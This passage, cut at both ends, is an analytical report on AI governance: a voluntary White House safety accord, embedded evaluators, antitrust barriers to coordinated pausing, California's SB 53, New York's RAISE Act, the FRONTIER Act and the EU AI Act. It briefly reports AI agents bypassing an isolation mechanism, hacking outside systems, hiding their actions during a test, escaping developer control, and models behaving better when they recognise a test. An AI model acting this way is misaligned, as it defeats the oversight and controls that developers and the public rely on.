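| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and stop it entering computer systems in unintended ways | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
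| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Team formed by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that hears from all of these people and oversees repairs | First compliance review by 31 January 2027, as an aim |

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work and no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. The auditors also have no agreed standard to audit against. They are due a month before the minimum standards, which the companies set themselves. The signatories promised to meet regularly and develop common standards. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions a framework for safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, but the accord doesn't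 require anyone to use it. Without a common standard, an auditor could truthfully report that a company follows its own rules even if those rules are poor.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Existing law gives such promises a little force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers about their practices, and investors can sue over misleading statements. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

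Several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, according to Deutscher, and they had not always worked. OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If so, another internal team might have changed little, since people inside the company had already warned of the risks. A board committee that heard from those people directly would have had a better chance of changing the outcome, provided it was willing to overrule the executives.

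### How embedded evaluation works

An outside evaluator typically gets a nearly finished model for a short time before release, tests it and reports the results. This process misses models a company keeps for internal use and problems that nobody thought to submit for testing. An embedded evaluator has lasting access similar to an employee's, and can in principle follow a model through its development and see how staff use it.

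Anthropic announced the first of these arrangements in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). It gave six people from METR access like that of an Anthropic employee. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive their developers, Transluce builds tools for studying how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Four specialists might catch a wider range of problems than one would, but the agreed scope may leave an evaluator with no right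 to follow a problem into another part of the company.

METR assessed AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing its conclusion, but it redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion. This problem is likely to recur because the best evidence about self-improving research often describes what makes the research faster, which a rival would want to know.

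### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic likened METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside the largest American banks. The comparison is fair as far as daily presence goes. People who are always there can notice changes that a visitor would miss, and they learn whom to ask.

Bank examiners have legal authority to examine all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a federal crime. If examiners find dangerous practices, their agencies can order the bank to stop, fine it and remove its managers. By contrast, METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, and METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything.

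Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its findings. Bank examination reports are confidential, so depositors and investors usually learn nothing from them. Examiners who have legal powers may also fail to use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not pushed hard enough for repairs. An evaluator that could publish its findings but not compel repairs might have alerted depositors sooner, but it might also have started the run on the bank.

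The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's June policy blueprint, raises the possibility of government-run assessments. With only about five frontier developers to cover, these could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. The institute also thinks that liability for severe harms would give a developer's other duties consequences, but that OpenAI stated it only as a single principle and left others to turn it into a workable standard. Government assessors would bring back the problems of the June review, including secret criteria and the risk of political favouritism, unless a statute addressed them.

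### What happened to earlier promises

In 2023 the Biden White House secured similar voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their models (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the commitments. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%. That figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because they have good reasons not to publish security details. But with so little disclosed, the public could not tell which companies had kept that promise.

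At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, in which each company explains which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Several leading companies published frameworks on time. xAI published a draft, then missed its own deadline for the final version.

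The frameworks changed as competition grew. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed it to pausing training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. In 2024 it added that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In early 2025 Google DeepMind presented some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, saying they would be effective only if others adopted them too. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the rival.

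In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense to the company while competitors were racing ahead. The replacement includes regular public risk reports and a safety roadmap.

A reasonable argument for these changes is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place at the frontier, the world may be no safer. But developers weakened the commitments under the kind of pressure the commitments were supposed to withstand. And if every developer has an escape clause that lets it relax its safeguards when a rival does, the least careful company near the frontier can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this decline but doesn't prevent it.

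### What voluntary action is good for

Voluntary measures are quick. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, and dates followed two months later. Congress rarely writes a law on a new technology that quickly. The developers also know things officials do not, such as which tests their models can detect and where the controls tend to fail. Embedded evaluators can find out some of this before anyone tries to write it into a regulation.

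They can also lead to legislation. In the accord, the signatories accept that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, a practice that began voluntarily.

The accord could just as easily take the place of a law. In May, sources at leading companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Voluntary promises get much of their force from the threat of such steps, and that threat disappears if the promises persuade officials that no law is needed. At the accord's launch, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility"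 for safety. Amodei, who had called for slower development earlier that month, described the accord as only "a start".

Promises to a president also last only as long as the president is interested in them. On his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to carry out safety evaluations.

Voluntary commitments have so far worked reasonably well when they involve tests, documents and access, which burden a company much less than a delay would. They have worked badly when keeping them would mean falling behind competitors. The accord includes commitments of the first kind but none of the second.

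### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

After the July break-ins, experts told Fortune that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed rules that bound them all at once. A private deal among four or five developers could be illegal, though it would seem much simpler.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, including many that fix prices or limit output, without weighing their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. A pact to delay better models limits what rivals offer their customers, so a court might condemn it without weighing its benefits. Individuals convicted of a criminal violation can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs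 can claim triple damages.

A safety defence may fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument on its merits, because antitrust law does not allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers who said they had to stop racing because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument.

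Governments have also pursued companies for agreeing on the pace of technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued American carmakers over an alleged agreement to hold back pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. European law is more explicit, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

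AI developers who agreed to a pause would be holding back a possible danger, rather than something that protected the public, as the carmakers did. A judge might well take that difference into account, and Article 101 has an exception for some agreements that promote progress and benefit consumers. But no court has ruled on a safety pause in AI, and few chief executives would want their company to be the first one tested in court.

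White House approval alone would not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued in their defence that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that tacit official approval gave no immunity, because Congress had set out how companies could obtain it. The regular meetings planned under the accord are probably safe while the companies discuss how to test models, but would become riskier if they also discussed release dates.

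AI companies that promise each other to slow down risk violating antitrust law. They can still lobby together for a law that would slow them all down, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. Each can also slow down on its own, even if it does so because it expects others to follow.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out in 2023 how such a promise might look. Their scheme has no fixed date or compute limit. A dangerous test result sets it off:

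1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as discovering software flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
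5. Work resumes when the models reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
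| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

The first version is close to what already happens, and Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others. The pausing agreement is binding, but a developer could pay the penalty and carry on, and it carries the greatest antitrust risk of the four. Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing. Until then, they favour the mutual auditor as a compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. Every developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells the other developers when one's model fails, so competitors don't need to talk to each other.

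Alaga and Schuett suggest that an intermediary could ease the antitrust problem, but they say they are not experts in antitrust law, and it might help less than they hope. In *United States v. Apple* (2015), an appeals court found that book publishers had conspired to raise e-book prices. Each publisher had signed its own contract with Apple, but Apple had organised an agreement among them. Developers would probably accept a mutual auditor only if their main rivals did too, and a court could treat that shared condition as an agreement among them.

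In 2023 only one organisation, ARC Evals, seemed able to do this kind of auditing. Now called METR, it has staff or assessors inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This makes it the closest thing yet to a mutual auditor, but it cannot order either company to pause. The accord could also make a single auditor less likely, since each signatory hires its own. Auditing is a profitable business, and a developer with several firms to choose from may pick a lenient one.

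The scheme has other weak points, most of which Alaga and Schuett acknowledge. They leave open how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause and how similar another model must be to fall under it. A developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up, and a leader might want one to hold back its rivals. If research on better algorithms continued during a pause, capabilities could jump when the pause ended. The tests can also be dangerous, because evaluators try to elicit the behaviour they fear. The July break-ins began with a test of this kind. Altman's decision to pause training afterwards resembled the second step of the scheme, but no arrangement existed for the third.

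### Legal protection for cooperation

Alaga and Schuett proposed looking into limited antitrust exemptions, which other industries have received for matters of public importance. OpenAI took up part of this idea in June when it asked for legal certainty about safety cooperation. How much a law would achieve depends on its wording. One that let companies share test results and warn each other about dangerous models would provide much of what evaluators need, but it might not cover an agreement to delay a product.

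The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. The letter would reassure them about prosecution, but customers and smaller rivals could still sue. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises, if the president finds a threat to national defence or preparedness. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI development would not require a new law, but the administration would have to want a slowdown and approve the terms.

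## State safety laws and the fight in Congress over a national standard

California and New York have turned some of the developers' voluntary promises into law. Congress has passed no frontier safety law. Its members disagree about what one should contain and whether it should override state laws on the same subject (federal preemption).

### What California's SB 53 requires

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, it would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training began, include a way to shut models down, and take steps to reduce risks, subject to outside audits. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* notes that Newsom shared the bill's goals but objected to its approach. In 2025 he signed *SB 53*, which relies mainly on disclosure.

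The law has applied since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue would be exempt from those duties, however capable its models were.

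A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it responds to those that are, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments.

These duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

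Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and may not cover the July break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a computer break-in rarely does. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hid their actions during a hacking test, so a lawyer could argue either way.

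SB 53 also adds whistleblower protections for employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the authorities or to a responsible colleague. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

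Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and a much smaller share of revenue for the companies at the frontier, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to changes (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier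 AI Models*, 2026).

The amendment brought the law close to California's. It adopted the same $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law doesn't require third-party audits or protect whistleblowers, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

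New York's law could still become the stronger of the two because it gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules. That office could add detail as the technology changes without waiting for the legislature, and large developers will pay for the oversight.

### The first year of SB 53

The public can read the companies' frameworks and model reports, but not much else. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. State agencies will publish anonymised totals for incidents and whistleblower reports, starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether companies had no serious problems, reported some or failed to report them. In New York, developers do not have to file anything until the law takes effect.

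One dispute became public in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project could not ask a court to interpret the rule, because only the attorney general can sue.

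### Following a plan or meeting a standard

A company can comply with SB 53 by following its own framework, even if that framework is weak. It can remove an inconvenient promise without anyone's permission, provided that it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore not have stopped a developer from doing what Anthropic did in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

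Under a law that sets a standard, by contrast, officials decide how safe a product must be, someone independent checks it, and the company cannot sell it if it fails. American regulators treat new medicines and airliners this way. An AI developer would have to present evidence that a model's risks were below a set limit, and an auditor would examine that evidence before release.

Supporters argue that only a law requiring all companies to pass the same audit removes the competitive pressure that undid the voluntary frameworks, because no company would then gain by skimping on safety. Legislators have been wary of requiring audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual independent audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but the final law does not. The draft's audits would only have checked whether companies followed their own protocols.

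The most serious objection is that testing is immature. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, and there is no agreement on how large a risk of which disaster is acceptable. An auditor with a veto might therefore block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Supporters reply that aviation regulators did not wait for a mature science of safety, and that their demands helped to create one. But aviation regulators learned from crashes, and regulation of catastrophic AI risk is meant to prevent the disasters it would otherwise learn from. The California Assembly's analysis quotes a warning that early measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Because present tests are weak, there is good reason not to let a single score decide whether a model is released, but much less reason to let developers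 assess themselves.

The cost to smaller firms depends on which companies the law covers. A rule for only the ten or so biggest spenders would spare startups, but it would also not cover a smaller company that copied a dangerous ability through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Lowering the spending threshold would cover more of those companies but would favour incumbents, who can most easily afford auditors.

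The worry about competitiveness is that Chinese developers would catch up while American models waited for approval. The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 was short compared with the American lead of some months, and a company can keep doing research while auditors examine a finished model. Audits that took weeks would reduce sales but probably wouldn't let Chinese developers catch up, though an indefinite block might do both.

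### Why release is a poor trigger

A release gives regulators a clear date and a finished product to test. Regulating at release works for harms to customers, since a model can't harm them before they have it, but it works poorly for risks from a model that a company uses for its own AI research. Such a model can escape its developer's control, as happened in July, or thieves can steal its weights. It can also help build its successor before anyone outside the company has examined it.

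A strict test at release could even make this problem worse, because it would give developers more reason to keep their best models for internal research and sell weaker ones. The safer products would not reduce the public's risk from that research.

SB 53 goes further on internal use of models than the federal review under the June executive order. A large developer's framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months.

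But the developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule, and the state receives a summary but no access to the model. The state cannot order the company to stop. Under the law, faster AI research is not in itself a catastrophic risk. A model that tripled the pace of research would matter only if the developer foresaw that this could lead to one of the listed kinds of mass harm.

A law could instead apply when training starts, but nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It could apply when serious internal use begins, but staff usually adopt a model gradually. Regular inspections avoid having to choose a date, but they have to be frequent. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so even a quarterly report could arrive after a company had replaced the model it described.

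### The executive branch against the states

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican lawmakers tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) but failed. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

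The order could not cancel any state law, because only Congress, or an agency using authority Congress has given it, can do that. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed each federal move on this ground, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

The administration can still argue that a state law violates the Constitution. The argument that SB 53 interferes with interstate commerce looks weak after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A free-speech challenge is more likely to succeed. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate controversial content. California could respond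 that requiring companies to disclose facts about a product's dangers is different from requiring them to disclose opinions about speech.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly passing AI laws six months after Trump's warning.

In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override some state AI laws, which it could not do on its own. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes barring states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for crimes that others commit with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. Congress would create no new rulemaking body for AI and would rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards. For frontier models, the main proposal is to ensure that security agencies have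 enough expertise to understand them. If Congress agreed, it would override laws like SB 53 without placing a comparable duty on developers.

OpenAI also wants preemption, but it wants Congress to copy the state laws first, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Its June blueprint adds yearly independent audits, which California and New York had dropped. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but it could not block their release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Certified assessors would also examine internal use and progress towards self-improving AI.

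The blueprint is much stronger than the White House proposal, but it would let the developer make the final decision on every release. Its duty to report incidents covers "deployed models", which may exclude a model that causes harm during an internal test. OpenAI disclosed such an incident seven weeks after publishing the blueprint.

### The bills in Congress

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

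Obernolte then took the frontier provisions out and put them in a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). He introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with five cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill goes well beyond the state laws.

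| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Bill |
| Heaviest duties apply to | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over three years |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit for large developers; assessment at least every six months for the largest |
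| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |

The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if it causes no injury, so the July break-ins would almost certainly have qualified. Commerce Department officials would set minimum requirements for frameworks and license the organisations that assess the largest developers. Those assessments would cover internal use.

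The assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is loose for a technology with large expected benefits. A model expected to bring $1 trillion of benefits would pass despite a 10% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $500 billion. The assessors would recommend repairs and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but they could not block a release.

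The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect at once and last up to 45 days. The company could get a hearing within the department, but no court could review the order during that time except on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the company could challenge it in court. The restrictions on Anthropic in June lasted about 18 days, so an order of that length under this bill could end before a judge examined its merits. The secretary would still have to notify Congress within three days.

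The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export law for that purpose, as they appear to have done against Anthropic, but they might still use it by citing a lesser danger.

In return, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. It is unclear from the wording whether SB 53, as an existing law, would survive. If it did not, there could be a gap between state and federal rules, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start, while developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks. The six-monthly assessments would begin even later, up to a year after the department licensed the first assessor. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal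 reports and sue companies that broke the federal law.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, is narrower. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI Systems* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that such proposals are dangerously unclear about who decides, what the switch turns off and when its use is justified. A switch controlled by the developer also would not affect copies of a model that others already hold.

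In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a different bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can stop, but the attempt failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Lawmakers also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a cabinet department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

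Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Public support without a statute

Polls suggest that most Americans favour regulation. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 46% of registered voters viewed AI negatively and 26% positively. Both polls predate the July break-ins, and both measure general attitudes. Someone who wants "rules" may be thinking of children's chatbots, jobs or data centres, none of which SB 53 addresses.

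The industry's preferences are more specific, and it has spent heavily to promote them. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024 on lobbying across all its interests. Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The group wants one national framework, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

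Some of the companies have asked for federal rules, so money alone does not explain the delay in Congress. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate but no quick way forward. Preemption is probably the largest obstacle. Many Republicans and companies will accept a national standard only if it replaces state laws, while many Democrats and safety groups won't give up those laws for a weak national standard. The White House opposes a new regulator, and its voluntary accord gives hesitant members a reason to wait.

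Differences between state frontier safety laws are still a small problem for companies, since New York rewrote its law to resemble California's, but companies often say they need preemption because they cannot follow fifty different laws. Preemption would mainly protect developers from stricter state laws in the future, which is why safety groups will not accept it without substantial concessions. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects differences between state laws to outlast the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.

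## The European Union's rules for the most capable models

The European Union has a binding law on frontier models, while Congress is still debating one. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both uses of AI, from chatbots to hiring software, and general-purpose models themselves. Since August 2025, any developer that offers such a model in Europe, even if it is based elsewhere, has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act ties this to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

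### What developers of the largest models must do

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so notice may be due well before release. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its test results or its number of business users.

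The developer then has four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and tampering

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. California's SB 53 covers a narrower range, limited to mass casualties and damage above $1 billion.

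A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Companies that sign its safety chapter write a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each. They test models periodically during development and again before release, and send the AI Office a report on each new model around the time it goes on sale. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find anyone qualified. The deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days. As in California, developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but in Europe they must justify that decision to a regulator that can demand changes.

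Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories also lacked the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the law and has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

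### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year delay to parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. A year later they got much of what they wanted for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending and policing, but no delay for frontier models.

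The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules, partly because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The new dates appear in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
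| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

A bank that builds a lending tool on a frontier model therefore has more time to comply, but the model's developer does not. The Act has always given developers until August 2027 to comply with its rules for models they were selling in Europe before August 2025, though few of those models are still near the frontier.

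### Why training compute is an unreliable measure of danger

Developers can tell in advance whether the law applies because they know roughly how much compute a training run will take. A regulator can check their figure against the chips they used. The threshold also exempts almost every small company. But the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities changes as the most advanced models improve, while the threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it.

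More efficient training lets capable models stay below the compute threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half that much compute. When it was released in January 2025, the model was still close to OpenAI's best released reasoning model in mathematics and coding.

Compute that a model uses after release doesn't count toward the threshold. Models often do better when they reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best one. A user with a large budget for inference may therefore get more capability from a model than its training compute would suggest.

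Distillation lets a small model copy abilities from one that cost far more to train. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the opening section, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generates a trillion tokens of training text for a new model with 70 billion parameters. At about two operations per parameter and token for generating text and six for training, the costs are:

- generating the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
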